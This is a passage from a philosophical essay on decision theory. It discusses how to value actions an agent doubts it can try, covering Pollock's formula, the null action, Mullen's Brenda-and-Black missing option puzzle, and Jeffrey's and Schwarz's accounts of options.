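*Thinking about Acting* also moves from policies to plans. This strengthens Morton's objection that allowing for one's limits may overwhelm a limited agent, because the agent now has to work out which of its plans are compatible as well as what it will be able to do. On Morton's reading of the theory, someone buying a paperback at an airport should see each book as part of a structured plan, and compare those plans in light of a still wider plan for much of their life.

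Pollock's answer is that the agent can take most of this for granted until it finds a reason not to. *Against Optimality* sets out four working assumptions:

1. The rough plans an agent makes to reach its goals are normally worth more than doing nothing.
2. The value of two plans combined is ordinarily the sum of their separate values.
3. When it isn't, a manageable amount of reasoning will reveal this.
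4. The agent can often repair the conflict without planning everything again.

The traveller can therefore judge the paperback by itself unless there is a sign of conflict, such as a full bag. In the fallback case, the second assumption is slightly wrong. Adding the scores for A and B gives $1.50, but the combined policy is worth $1.45. The 5-cent difference comes from the 5% chance of giving up B's dollar because A is available.

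Pollock's *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* offers a puzzle that supports this answer. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. You get $100 for each block removed, and each push costs $2. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. A push always works on a dry block but works only 10% of the time on a greasy one. You have 300 turns, and between turns you can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

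Everyone Pollock gave this problem to immediately saw that you should push each button once and never look. The first push on a block has an expected gain of $100 × 0.55 − $2 = $53. If a block is still there after a push, it must be greasy, so pushing again has an expected gain of only $100 × 0.1 − $2 = $8. But if a planning program worked through every state of knowledge it could reach, the number of states would have more than 700 digits. Pollock suggests planning for one block, applying the same plan to the others, and checking whether the plans interfere, which is closer to what people seem to do.

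The puzzle shows that people can find the best plan without considering every possibility, but it is an easy case for Pollock's method because the plans for different blocks don't interfere. Plans in ordinary life compete for time, money and energy, and the more often they do, the more checking and repair the method requires.

Morton recognises that Pollock doesn't ask anyone to optimise a plan for their whole life. People can keep a rough overall plan for as long as it serves them well, and save careful calculation for smaller plans. Morton still objects that Pollock hasn't justified this division of effort. Even if each procedure uses an agent's limited resources efficiently, the combination may not.

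## What an action that cannot be attempted is worth

Pollock's formula is undefined for an action that the agent is certain it cannot try. He assigns such an action a score of 0 and gives no reason for choosing 0 over any other number. Earlier in the same paper, he held that an action we know we cannot try should not be a contender. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee that, because the action would still rank above any alternative with a negative score.

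The stipulation is less arbitrary than it may look, although the arguments for it below are not Pollock's.

### Why zero

One argument uses the equivalence between his measure and the gain from the policy of trying an action if one can. For an agent that is certain it cannot try, that policy amounts to doing nothing. The policy is therefore worth EV(nil), and what it gains over doing nothing is

EV(nil) − EV(nil) = 0

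Pollock comes close to this when he says that the policy of doing nothing if some condition holds, and nothing otherwise, is just the null action. He doesn't apply this to impossible actions, but a policy of acting only if a condition holds also leads to doing nothing when the condition never holds.

This argument drops the term "0 multiplied by an undefined value" from the formula for the policy's value. That seems legitimate, since the product is 0 whatever number replaces the undefined value.

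Another argument for stipulating a score of 0 is that it fits the scores of actions you are very unlikely to be able to try. Suppose trying A could never leave you more than $1,000 better or worse off than doing nothing. If you have a one-in-a-million chance of being able to try A, its score is within a tenth of a cent of 0, and the score approaches 0 as that chance shrinks to 0.

The pattern depends on the gains being limited. In a series of competitions, for example, the prize could rise as the chance of being allowed to enter falls, so that a 10% chance goes with a prize of $100, a 1% chance with $1,000, and so on. Entering is free and every entrant wins. Every competition in the series then scores $10, however small the chance of entry, so the argument from the pattern doesn't support giving 0 to a competition that you certainly cannot enter. The argument from policies still supports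 0, because someone who is certain to be turned away will do nothing.

The 0 measures a gain, so it means "no better or worse than doing nothing" on every utility scale. An expected value of 0 would have been arbitrary, because the zero point of a utility scale is a convention.

The result is sensible in Hedden's example of bringing it about that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Nobody can try to do that, so it scores 0 and ranks below any available action that would do some good.

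### Two bad contracts and an impossible one

Things look stranger when no available action on the list does any good. Suppose you have two contracts in front of you. Signing the first would cost you $3, signing the second would cost you $5, and neither would bring you anything in return. Signing neither costs nothing. Your list also includes a third contract, but you watched the other party shred the only copy, and you are certain that you can't even try to sign it. The scores are

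First contract: 1 × (−3 − 0) = −3

Second contract: 1 × (−5 − 0) = −5

Third contract: 0, by stipulation

The third contract has the highest score, so you should choose to sign it. The example is invented, and Pollock doesn't discuss anything like it.

Following this advice does you no harm, although it sounds absurd. On Pollock's view, choosing the third contract commits you only to trying to sign it if you can, so you do nothing and keep your money, which is the best available result. The zero also doesn't mislead you when doing nothing is expensive. If you had to pay a $20 fine for signing neither real contract, EV(nil) would be −20 and the two real contracts would score 17 and 15, so you would sign the first.

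The advice becomes harmful if you treat it as a reason to do anything else, such as paying a courier $2 to fetch the third contract. Pollock's account of plans gives the right result here if you evaluate the whole plan. An agent can try a simple plan exactly when it can try the first step, so a plan automatically scores 0 only if its first step cannot be tried. If a later step cannot be tried, that step adds 0 but the earlier steps still count, so paying the courier and then signing the contract scores −2 + 0 = −2. You would go wrong if you chose the contract because it scored 0 and only then worked out how to get it.

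The advice also has a problem if taken literally. If "ought" implies "can", it isn't true that you ought to sign a contract you cannot sign, even if nobody loses money when you are told to sign it.

### Striking it off the list or adding "do nothing"

Removing the third contract from the list is the natural reaction, and it makes the advice worse if nothing else changes. Only the two real contracts remain, with scores of −3 and −5, so the advice is to sign the first and lose $3. The list had left out the option of signing neither, and the impossible contract was standing in for it. Pollock mentions removing the contract in passing, before turning to actions that the agent merely doubts it can try.

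Removing impossible actions also does nothing about actions that are almost impossible. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that another copy of the third contract has survived, and that signing it would cost you $1,000. Its score is

0.001 × (−1000 − 0) = −1

which is higher than −3 or −5. You should now commit yourself to signing a ruinous contract if it turns up, because it probably won't. The zero stipulation plays no part in this result, and neither would a rule against impossible actions, because this one is possible.

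Adding "do nothing" to the list solves both problems. Its score is 0, since it gains nothing over itself. The table shows the choice each rule recommends and that choice's expected cost.

| Rule | Third contract impossible | Third contract almost impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible actions score 0 | third contract, $0 | third contract, $1 |
| Remove impossible actions | first contract, $3 | third contract, $1 |
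| Impossible actions score 0, and nil is listed | nil or third contract, $0 | nil, $0 |
| Remove impossible actions, and nil is listed | nil, $0 | nil, $0 |

Pollock allows nil on the list of alternatives but doesn't require it, because he wants to assume as little as possible about where the list comes from. Listing nil doesn't change the baseline the way listing a book did earlier, because he then defines nil as performing none of the *other* alternatives, so it covers the same possibilities as before.

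Pollock's later work makes more use of the null action. In the puzzle about greasy blocks in *Against Optimality*, he counts it among the things the agent can do at each turn, along with pushing a button and looking at the table. His rule for changing a master plan goes further by requiring a *positive* expected gain. None of −3, −5 and 0 is positive, so an agent following this rule would sign nothing, and it would never adopt a plan just because the plan was impossible. The rule therefore works as an answer to this problem, though Pollock doesn't present it as one.

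If nil is on the list, the agent behaves the same whether impossible actions score 0 or are left off. An impossible action can rank first only if the top score is 0, and then nil ties with it. Removing the impossible action doesn't change nil either, because the agent already isn't doing what it cannot do.

A preference between the two must therefore rest on other grounds. Removing impossible actions ensures that the theory never recommends one. But it also restricts a theory whose appeal was that it could evaluate every action. This restriction is much milder than the one Pollock rejected, because an action would need only some chance of being available, not certainty. Mullen draws a similar line. He denies that a decision is an option if the agent is certain she cannot make it, but he still looks for some option to represent a decision she merely doubts she can make.

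Keeping the action and giving it a score of 0 avoids a jump when doubt about whether the agent can attempt it becomes certainty that it can't. Mullen observes, in discussing whether such doubts are relevant, that being unsure one can make a decision and being sure one cannot differ only in degree. An agent that keeps impossible actions on its list also needs no separate procedure for removing an action once it is certain the action is impossible, or for restoring it if the agent later learns it was mistaken. It is probably simplest to keep the zero, list nil, and break ties in favour of nil.

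### When doing nothing has probability zero

Nil can cause the same difficulty that it has just helped to solve. Suppose your business cannot open without one of the two real contracts, and you are certain that you will sign one of them. Your credence in nil, signing neither, is then 0, so the ratio formula leaves EV(nil given can-try-A) undefined, and the score of each contract depends on that value. Yet you could still sign neither, just as the student could have studied even when she was certain that she wouldn't.

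In one respect this is worse than the difficulty about impossible actions. Only signing the shredded contract lacked a value in that case, but when nil has no value, every alternative lacks a score. The zero stipulation doesn't help, because it applies only to actions you are certain you cannot try, and you are certain you can sign either contract. Pollock calls nil a computational device when it is not on the list, but it cannot be used in a computation if it has no value. He does not discuss this problem.

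The value of nil hardly matters if every alternative is certain to be available. If x is that missing value, the two contracts score −3 − x and −5 − x, so the first ranks higher whatever x is. One could leave nil out and compare the expected values directly.

When the alternatives differ in how likely they are to be available, x can decide the matter. Take again the action A that is worth 20 and has a 50% chance of being available, and the action B that is worth 11 and is certain to be. Suppose you are certain to do A if you can and B if you can't, so that you never do nothing. The scores are

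A: 0.5 × (20 − x)

B: 11 − x

and A ranks higher only if x is more than 2. Your own credences don't say whether it is. In this example, however, you have no need of x, because you already know what you would do if A proved impossible. You can compare policies with fallbacks instead, and their values don't depend on x.

### Reading the null action causally

If the agent has no such fallback in mind, the remaining remedy is to read nil causally. An agent can be certain that it will act and still have a view about what *would* happen if it didn't.

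Pollock's own version of causal decision theory shows how this can work. If the laws of nature fix every outcome, he identifies the causal probability of an outcome given an action with the probability that the world is already in a state which, together with the action, guarantees the outcome. No probability for the action enters into it. Suppose you think it 20% likely that your lease contains a clause imposing a $20 fine on tenants who sign neither contract, and that the landlord would be certain to enforce it. Then

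EV(nil) = −20 × 0.2 = −4

even if you are certain that you will sign something. The first contract now scores −3 − (−4) = 1 and the second −5 − (−4) = −1.

The remedy is incomplete when the outcome depends on chance, as it does if the landlord enforces the clause only sometimes. Pollock's general definition takes the probability of each outcome given the action *and* each possible background state, then averages these probabilities using the agent's present probabilities for the background states. Changing to a causal theory therefore removes the action from the weights but not from the probabilities being averaged. One of those is the probability of a fine given that the clause exists and you sign neither contract. Since you give no credence to signing neither, the ratio formula leaves this probability undefined too.

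That figure has to come from somewhere else. It could be an objective probability, the kind Pollock prefers, perhaps based on how often landlords enforce such clauses. It could also be your credence in the conditional "if I signed neither, I would be fined", which is how Mullen formulates causal decision theory, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper. So reading nil causally solves the problem only if you don't use the ratio to define causal probability.

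Asking what would happen if you did nothing does not help when the alternatives leave no room for doing nothing. If your list is "open the window" and "leave it shut", you have to do one or the other. Pollock's definition avoids this problem because leaving the window shut is just not performing the other alternative, so it can count as nil. If the window may be stuck, it will also stay shut if you find that you cannot try to open it.

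## When the agent doubts that it can even decide

An agent who cannot try an action usually loses only the opportunity to take it. A player whose airplane is gone cannot attack with it, but planning to use it didn't make matters worse. Mullen, however, describes an agent who might be harmed merely by being about to make a decision, and he calls the difficulty this creates the missing option puzzle.

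### Brenda and Black

Brenda is hiking when she comes to a raging creek. She would slightly prefer crossing it and carrying on to going home and watching television. She is certain that she can go home. But she thinks it 50% likely that she can't even decide to ford the creek, because a being called Black may be ready to strike her down just before she makes that decision. Black won't in fact interfere, though she doesn't know it. Mullen gives carrying on with the hike a utility of 10, a strike −50 and going home 0. With so much to lose and so little to gain, Brenda should surely go home. Yet

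EV(decide to ford) = 10 × 1 + (−50) × 0 = 10

EV(go home) = 0

The possibilities in which Brenda decides to ford are all ones in which Black has left her alone, so the average contains no strikes.

Hedden's Jane doubted that she would get across a similar creek if she decided to. Ranking her decisions instead of her actions accounted for that doubt, because a decision to cross can result in a failed crossing. Black's attack would come before the decision, so it cannot result from it. Everyone agrees that Brenda should consider a being who might strike her after she fords the creek, and Mullen finds it arbitrary to ignore one who might strike a little earlier.

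One could look for a still earlier mental act. Perhaps Brenda has to *will* to ford the creek before she can decide to, and Black would strike between the two. Then a strike is a possible outcome of willing, and if half of her willings would end in one,

EV(will to ford) = 10 × 0.5 + (−50) × 0.5 = −20

which gives the right advice. But Brenda might instead suspect that Black would strike just before she willed anything, and the value of willing would go back up to 10. The same thing happens with intending, trying or any other mental act, since one can always imagine Black arriving just ahead of it.

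Causal decision theory doesn't help either. Its evaluation depends on what would happen if Brenda decided to ford the creek. She is certain that if she did, Black would not have struck, so the −50 again gets a weight of 0.

### Setting such cases aside

Schwarz imagines that you can turn left or right and have good reason to turn left, but a demon monitoring your brain will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. The only decision you can make is to turn right, but a rational person in your place would be struck down before making it, because they would be about to decide to turn left. So it seems that turning left is one of your options even though you can't choose it, and that a rational agent doesn't always choose its best option. In another version, the demon swaps your decisions. If you start to decide to turn left, it makes you decide to turn right. The better your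 reasons for turning left, the more confidently we should expect you to turn right.

Schwarz would rather not give up central parts of decision theory over this, and is inclined to restrict the theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. Excluding only people with demons would be a small loss, but a footnote raises the greater worry that the restriction might also exclude people who merely *suspect* that there is a demon, since for them too the probability of a strike given a decision to turn left is 0. Schwarz also allows that people can doubt whether they have the willpower to make a decision. If everyone with such a doubt were excluded, decision theory would not apply to many people who are thinking of giving up smoking.

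Mullen makes a similar point. A hiker who gives some credence to a demon striking her down is less far-fetched than one whom a demon does strike down, and a credence of 0.05 would raise the same problem as 0.5. A phobia of water could give her the same doubt without any demon.

Another way to avoid the puzzle is to say that fording isn't one of Brenda's options. Going home is then her only option, so the theory correctly tells her to go home. Mullen replies with Cathy, who differs from Brenda only in wanting to continue her hike enough to make the risk worth taking. If carrying on were worth 100 to her, an even chance of 100 or −50 would average 25, well above the 0 for going home. Cathy should go for the creek, so she must have an option that corresponds to doing so. How much someone wants an outcome shouldn't affect which options she has, so Brenda must have that option too. If the puzzle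 had no solution, Mullen would sooner conclude that Brenda's doubts about deciding are irrelevant than deny that she has this option.

### Averaging over decision problems

Perhaps Brenda is simply unsure which choice she faces. If Black is there, going home is her only option. If he isn't, she can go home or ford the creek. One could work out each option's expected value within each of these decision problems, then average the results using her credence that she faces each problem. Fording is an option only in the problem without Black, so

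Ford: 10 × 0.5 = 5

Go home: 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0

and Brenda should ford the creek. This is the wrong verdict, and it is easy to see why. The method takes account of the *probability* that Brenda cannot decide to ford, but not of what would happen to her in that case. A strike could be worth −5,000 and fording would still score 5.

Mullen rejects the method for this reason. It has another defect, which he doesn't mention. Adding 100 to every utility should make no difference, but it reverses the advice, because fording then scores 110 × 0.5 = 55 and going home scores 100. This is the same mistake as discounting the whole $20 instead of the extra $10 in Pollock's example.

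### Fording or being struck down

The −50 has to enter the calculation somewhere, so one might take Brenda's option to be a disjunction:

Brenda fords the creek or Black strikes her down.

This is true whether she gets across or Black stops her, and false if she goes home. Its expected value therefore includes the strikes, so the advice to Brenda is sensible.

Mullen tests the idea on a different hiker from Hedden's, also called Jane. She has the same preferences as Brenda but doubts both decisions. Her credence is 0.5 that she can decide to ford and 0.8 that she can decide to go home, because Black might strike just before either decision. Her options would then be "Jane fords the creek or Black strikes her down" and "Jane goes home or Black strikes her down". Each is true whenever Black strikes, whichever decision Jane was about to make. The value of each option therefore includes strikes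 that she would suffer only when about to make the other decision.

Some invented figures show how much damage this can do. Use Brenda's utilities, and suppose that Jane's inclinations tell her nothing about where Black is lying in wait. If she is 90% likely to be heading for a decision to ford, her credences are

- 0.45 that she fords and 0.45 that Black strikes as she is about to decide to
- 0.08 that she goes home and 0.02 that Black strikes as she is about to decide to.

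Black strikes in 0.47 of the total, so

EV(home or strike) = (0 × 0.08 − 50 × 0.47) / 0.55 ≈ −43

EV(ford or strike) = (10 × 0.45 − 50 × 0.47) / 0.92 ≈ −21

and Jane should head for the creek. But heading for the creek carries a 50% risk of a strike, against 20% for heading home, and the hike is worth only 10 more than the television. If she had been as likely to head one way as the other, the values would have been about −25 for the creek and −23 for home, and the advice would have been to go home. So the disjunctions can recommend the more dangerous choice just because Jane expects to make it.

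One could narrow the disjunction to "Jane fords the creek, or Black strikes her *just as she is about to decide to ford it*". Mullen sympathizes with this, but asks what it means for someone to be about to make a decision that she never makes. The natural answer is that she would have made it if nothing had intervened, which leads to his own proposal.

### If she were able to, she would

Mullen's solution is that Brenda's missing option is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may not be actual:

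If Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it.

This is true if she fords the creek, because she was able to decide to and did. It is also true if Black strikes her down as she is about to decide, since in the most similar situation without Black she goes on to make the decision. It is false if she goes home, because being able to decide to ford would not have changed her mind. Let C be the counterfactual. Then

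EV(C) = 10 × P(she fords given C) − 50 × P(Black strikes given C)

This equals 0, the value of going home, when Brenda thinks a strike is exactly one fifth as likely as fording, which means C comes with a one-in-six chance of a strike. If a strike is more likely than that, she should go home.

Her even credence about whether she can decide to ford doesn't settle the two probabilities in the formula, as Mullen points out. If being inclined to ford the creek is no evidence about whether Black is there, both probabilities are 0.5, and C is worth −20. But suppose Brenda believes that people who come near Black tend to feel uneasy and lose interest in whatever he is guarding. Let her be 90% likely to want to ford if he is absent and 10% likely if he is present. Given C, the probability of a strike is then only 0.1, and

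EV(C) = 10 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.1 = 4

on the evidential reading, which Mullen uses for simplicity. A causal theorist would keep the probability that Black is there at 0.5, since Brenda's wishes don't affect where he goes, and would still value the option at −20. The disagreement resembles the one about the smoker's gene, and an evidential theorist could again reply that Brenda can already feel whether she wants to cross.

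For Mullen's Jane, the options are the counterfactual about fording and a matching one about going home. Each is true only when she makes the decision in question or Black stops her from making it. On the same invented figures, the results no longer depend on which way she expects to go:

| Chance that Jane is heading for the creek | Home or strike | Ford or strike | Counterfactual about home | Counterfactual about fording |
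|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −23 | −25 | −10 | −20 |
| 90% | −43 | −21 | −10 | −20 |

Going home comes out ahead in both rows, as it should.

Mullen also argues that Black cannot preempt the counterfactual as he could preempt willing. Willing, deciding and trying are events in the process that leads to Brenda's crossing the creek, so Black can always intervene before any of them. The counterfactual doesn't describe an event in that process, so there is no moment just before it when he could intervene.

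This seems right about strikes but is less clear for other kinds of interference. Mullen says Black might *persuade* Brenda to go home, and that this wouldn't obviously count against fording. But suppose Black would instead forcibly remove her wish to ford, breaking her leg in the process. If Brenda is then unable to decide to ford, the counterfactual is true, because without Black she would have decided to, and the broken leg counts against fording, as it should. If she is still able to decide to ford but no longer wants to, the counterfactual is false, and the calculation leaves out the leg. Mullen says he needn't settle which interruptions are relevant, because a strike clearly is and that is enough to create the puzzle. But applying the solution more widely would require settling what counts as being able to decide.

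### What Pollock's formula says about Brenda

Pollock's measure allows for the chance that an agent cannot try, so it looks well suited to Brenda. The equivalent policy, fording if she can and otherwise doing nothing, is worth

10 × 0.5 + EV(nil given she cannot try) × 0.5

and everything turns on what it means for her to do nothing when Black is there. Mullen suggests that if she performs no action at all, he has plausibly struck her down. But Pollock defines nil only as performing none of the alternatives, and Brenda would also satisfy that definition by standing safely on the bank without making up her mind. Neither of them works out the difference, but it is easy to do. If nil means that Black strikes,

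Fording policy: 10 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = −20

If nil means that she stands there unharmed, and standing there is worth 0,

Fording policy: 10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5

Going home is worth 0 either way, so Brenda should go home on the first reading and ford the creek on the second. The second reading's value of 5 matches the result of averaging over decision problems, and it is wrong for the same reason, because it leaves out the strike. The two readings can also be mixed. If q is the probability of a strike given that she does nothing and Black is there, the policy is worth 5 − 25q, and going home is better only when q is above 0.2.

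The reading that gives the right verdict does so for an odd reason. Pollock's formula subtracts a different value of nil for each action. Brenda can try to ford only when Black is absent, and then doing nothing is harmless, so fording scores 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. She can always try to go home, so the formula subtracts the overall value of nil, which is −50 × 0.5 = −25, and going home scores 0 − (−25) = 25. Going home wins by 20, as it did when we compared the policies. But it wins because the formula credits it for escaping Black rather than penalizing fording for provoking him, even though he would leave Brenda alone if she neither went home nor prepared to ford.

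The causal reading of nil, which gave doing nothing a value in the case of the two contracts, makes matters worse here. It concerns what *would* happen if Brenda did nothing, and she would be safe. This is the reading on which she should ford the creek.

Pollock's own examples don't raise this difficulty because the obstacles in them don't depend on what the agent is inclined to choose. Whether the enemy destroys the airplane doesn't depend on whether you were about to use it, so it is reasonable to value the cases in which you can't attack as if you did nothing. Black, however, strikes only if Brenda is about to choose the creek, so adopting the policy can hurt her even when she cannot carry out its first step. One could count being about to decide as *trying* to ford. Brenda would then be certain that she could try, and the attempt would be worth −20, as it should be. But this stretches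 Pollock's account, which requires her to be carrying out a plan in order to try. Black could also strike before she was even about to decide.

### Jane's doubts and Pollock's policies

Mullen grants that Pollock's policy works for Brenda but argues that it fails for Jane in the same way as the disjunction. This objection doesn't rest on the ambiguity of nil. One of Jane's policies is to try to ford if she can and otherwise do nothing, and the other is to try to go home if she can and otherwise do nothing. In some of the cases where she can't try to go home, Black strikes her as she is about to decide to *ford*. The value of the going-home policy therefore depends partly on strikes that have nothing to do with going home, and the fording policy has the corresponding problem.

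The charge is correct, but the fault is less serious than in the disjunction. Pollock fixes the weights at Jane's credences that she can and cannot try, so her expectation of going one way or the other doesn't alter them. If a strike is worth −50 whenever it comes, it doesn't matter which strikes enter the average:

Home policy: 0 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = −10

Fording policy: 10 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = −20

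These are the same values as for the counterfactuals.

The two proposals come apart when some strikes are worse than others. Suppose that Black would only stun Jane if she were about to go home, which is worth −5, but that a strike at the creek is still worth −50. Suppose also that whenever he is guarding the way home he is guarding the creek too, and that she is 90% likely to be heading for the creek. Going home should be worth −5 × 0.2 = −1. But if she can't try to go home, there is a 90% chance that what actually befalls her is the worse strike, so Pollock's policy of going home is worth

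0.2 × (−50 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.1) = −9.1

This doesn't change the advice when the hike is worth only 10, but it would if the hike were worth 40. Going home would then be worth −1 and fording −5 under the counterfactuals, compared with −9.1 and about −4 under Pollock's policies, so Jane would go to the creek when she should have gone home.

### Whether anyone can choose a counterfactual

Telling Cathy, the hiker, to choose "if I were able to decide to ford the creek, I would" amounts to telling her to decide to ford it. This is ordinary advice, though the wording sounds peculiar. Mullen explains that an agent chooses a proposition by making it true, which means acting in such a way that it is true, and Cathy makes her counterfactual true only by deciding to ford the creek. If Black really is there, she can do no part of her best option, so on Mullen's rule there is nothing she ought to do.

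But this explanation brings back part of the puzzle. Mullen distinguishes the counterfactual from the claim that Brenda *makes it true*. When Black strikes her down, the counterfactual is true but she doesn't make it true, because she doesn't act at all. It follows that

EV(Brenda makes C true) = 10

since she makes C true only in the cases where she decides to ford. The theory ranks the counterfactual, which is worth −20 if her inclinations are no evidence about Black, and then tells her whether to do something that would itself have had a value of 10. If an option has to be something that an agent does, Brenda still doesn't have one with the right value.

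Mullen accepts that the counterfactual isn't like an action. For people with Brenda's kind of doubt, he also drops his requirement that an agent be certain she can take each of her options. Brenda is only as confident that she can make the counterfactual true as she is that she can decide to ford the creek. His complete list of an agent's options therefore consists of the decisions she is certain she can make and a counterfactual for each decision she is unsure she can make. A decision she is certain she cannot make adds nothing to the list.

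Mullen observes that something similar happens in discussions of moral luck, where some philosophers hold that luck makes no difference to how responsible people are for what they do. Suppose George kills someone and Georg fails to only because he happens to sleep all day. Georg may never have formed an intention to kill that day, so these philosophers cannot trace both men's responsibility to a shared intention. They appeal instead to the fact that each *would* have killed in the right circumstances. The parallel gives some support to the idea that we can judge people by what they would have done, but George and Georg are not choosing anything when we judge them.

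Hedden had already moved some way towards this in *Options and the Subjective Ought*, a chapter of his thesis. He writes that if a demon blocks your best decision, you ought to *be in a state* of being about to make it. Like the counterfactual, that state can hold whether you make the decision or the demon stops you. Hedden doesn't treat it as an option, and Black could intervene before Brenda reached that state.

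The counterfactual describes how Brenda's deliberation would come out if nothing interfered. Her beliefs and desires can settle that result even when Black prevents the decision itself, so it makes sense to count the risk of a strike against it. She can choose the result in the sense that she can make up her mind one way or the other, but she can't perform it. And if making up her mind is itself something she does, Black could strike before she has done it.

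## Changing what is evaluated: Jeffrey's gambles and Schwarz's option tags

Mullen lets an agent choose a counterfactual, which no one can perform. Richard Jeffrey and Wolfgang Schwarz also look for objects of choice that are not actions, but they start from a more ordinary case, an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. His posture and the angle of his rifle reflect what he knows about the wind and the rifle, and he adjusts both if the wind picks up. He can hold his joints in thousands of slightly different ways, and he could not describe the differences.

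Jeffrey introduced the marksman in a 1968 paper. Schwarz uses him to show that two reasonable demands on a list of options are hard to meet together. One, which Schwarz calls Cover, is that for anything the agent can make true, the list must include an option that would make it true if chosen. If someone can turn left or right, their list needs one option that would take them left and another that would take them right. Cover likewise requires a separate option for every aim the marksman can take.

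The other demand, Deliberational Certainty, is that the agent must be able to become certain of an option just by choosing it. This is the condition that earlier excluded "eat the blueberry". Standard models of choice, including those that AI researchers use, imply it because they have the agent assign probability 1 to whatever option it chooses.

"Shoot at the target" fails the first demand, since it describes all the marksman's aims equally well. The exact angles of his joints would distinguish them, but he could not become certain of those angles by deciding anything. If someone offered him a prize for holding his joints at one precise set of angles, and doing so were one of his options, that option would be certain to win and he would be irrational to choose any other. But he isn't irrational to choose another aim, because he has no idea which one would win.

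Describing the marksman's decisions instead of his acts doesn't help. "He decides to shoot at the target" is again too vague, and he could not tell which decision would count as "he decides to hold his joints at these angles". Schwarz adds that people can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have decided at all. Attempts are also hard to describe precisely. Even if Holguín and Lederman are right that nobody can try to try and fail, the marksman would need thousands of different attempts that he has no words to distinguish.

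One could reply that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target, and that his body does the rest. Schwarz answers that the marksman's goals and information explain why he points the rifle one way rather than another, so the direction is a voluntary choice even if he doesn't consciously think about it. This seems right about adjusting for the wind, but it is less clear how many of his finer movements are also choices. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz allows that a diner who orders pasta usually leaves the movements of tongue and lips to lower-level systems. The marksman may therefore have fewer options than he has joint positions, but he surely has more than he can describe.

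The blog post *What are our options? (again)* looks for a level of detail that is neither too fine nor too coarse. Its example is Bob, who suspects, correctly, that a button is a light switch. "Turn on the light by pressing the button" is too detailed to be an option, because it ignores the chance that the button does something else. Schwarz had once proposed that an option may entail only things the agent could make true *and* could make false. This rules out "turn on the light by pressing the button", which entails that the button is a light switch, because Bob cannot make that false. But it allows "press the button if and only if it is a light switch", which Bob can make true by pressing. If there were a prize for pressing light switches and leaving other buttons alone, this option would be certain to win it, although Bob doesn't know for certain how to take it. Deliberational Certainty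 excludes this option, because deciding to press would not make Bob certain that he had met the condition.

### Choosing a set of probabilities

Jeffrey had met a similar problem in the theory of learning. On the simplest account, you learn something by becoming certain of it and adjusting your other beliefs to fit. But looking at a cloudy sky doesn't make you certain that it is cloudy. Saying that you become certain that it *looks* cloudy isn't enough either, because that description leaves out subtle details that affect your beliefs about the weather. Jeffrey proposed that an experience can change the probabilities of several propositions without making any of them certain. A look through a dirty window might raise your credence in clouds from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower your credence in a clear sky from 0.5 to 0.1.

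Jeffrey made a parallel proposal about choice in *The Logic of Decision*, quoted in Herrmann's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Irvine, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. An agent may decide on an act that "must be described as changing the probabilities of two or more propositions", which Jeffrey calls a probabilistic act. In the simplest case, one proposition, B, is good and the other is bad, and we say that the agent is *trying* to make B true. If deciding on the act would bring the probability of B very close to 1, we may say that the agent believes it can make B happen if it chooses. On this account, what you can only try to do differs in degree from what you believe you can do.

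Schwarz illustrates the proposal with a robot that is considering moving to the left. It gives a probability of 0.2 to something interfering, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. "Move left" is therefore not an adequate description of its option. What it can choose is a kind of gamble, in which it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, it is natural to value the gamble at

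10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 8

The possibility of failure is now part of the option. But a gamble is not a proposition, so it can't take the place of A in "the probability of O given A", and the expected-value formula needs revising. Schwarz considers this a drawback, but thinks there is a more basic problem.

### Where the probabilities come from

The robot has to work out that a particular motor signal would give it an 80% chance of moving left. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, it has to work out the new chance, which may be only 50%. Jeffrey's model doesn't include an account of how the robot works out these chances.

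A programmer could write a rule. In Schwarz's example, the robot always moves on a firm floor with no wall, moves half the time on a slippery floor with no wall, and never moves if there is a wall. The rule is therefore

P(move left) = P(no wall, firm floor) + 0.5 × P(no wall, slippery floor)

Suppose the robot's credences are 0.7 for a firm floor with no wall, 0.2 for a slippery floor with no wall, and 0.1 for a wall. The rule gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the robot then sees a puddle and its first two credences change to 0.1 and 0.8, the rule gives 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

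This gets the example right, but Schwarz objects that it is too inflexible because the 0.5 for slippery floors is fixed. If the robot gets new tyres and starts moving three times out of four on wet floors, it should raise its estimate after the puddle to 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7. To do so, it needs beliefs about what happens when it sends the signal, but a gamble contains only the results.

Herrmann approaches options from the agent's existing beliefs. Jeffrey's theory takes the list of options as given, and Herrmann wants to derive it from the agent's own probabilities and values. The idea is that if you have some control over whether you do something, learning that it would be good should make it more probable that you will do it. In Herrmann's example, the titan Hyperion is deliberating about whether to fight the young god Apollo, and would rather not if Apollo's sister Artemis is going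 to help. If Hyperion has partial control over whether he fights, then

P(stay out given that he learns Artemis is coming) > P(stay out given that Artemis is coming)

The right-hand side includes cases in which she comes and he doesn't find out. If the left-hand side is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.5, the news itself makes a difference, which suggests that he regards the fight as partly up to him. There must also be something he could learn that would favour fighting and make it more probable in the same way.

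When a choice has more than two possibilities, the expected value can fall even though the best possibility becomes more probable. Suppose the possibilities are worth 10, 9 and −100, and the agent's response to some news changes their probabilities from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected value then falls from −1.6 to −12.4. Herrmann therefore also requires that none of the other possibilities become more probable.

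These conditions test whether an agent thinks it has some control, though Herrmann leaves open whether meeting them is sufficient. They don't fully answer Schwarz's question. Hyperion's 0.8 is a prediction of how he will respond to news, but the robot needs to know what would follow from each signal it could send, including those it is not inclined to send.

### A tag for each choice

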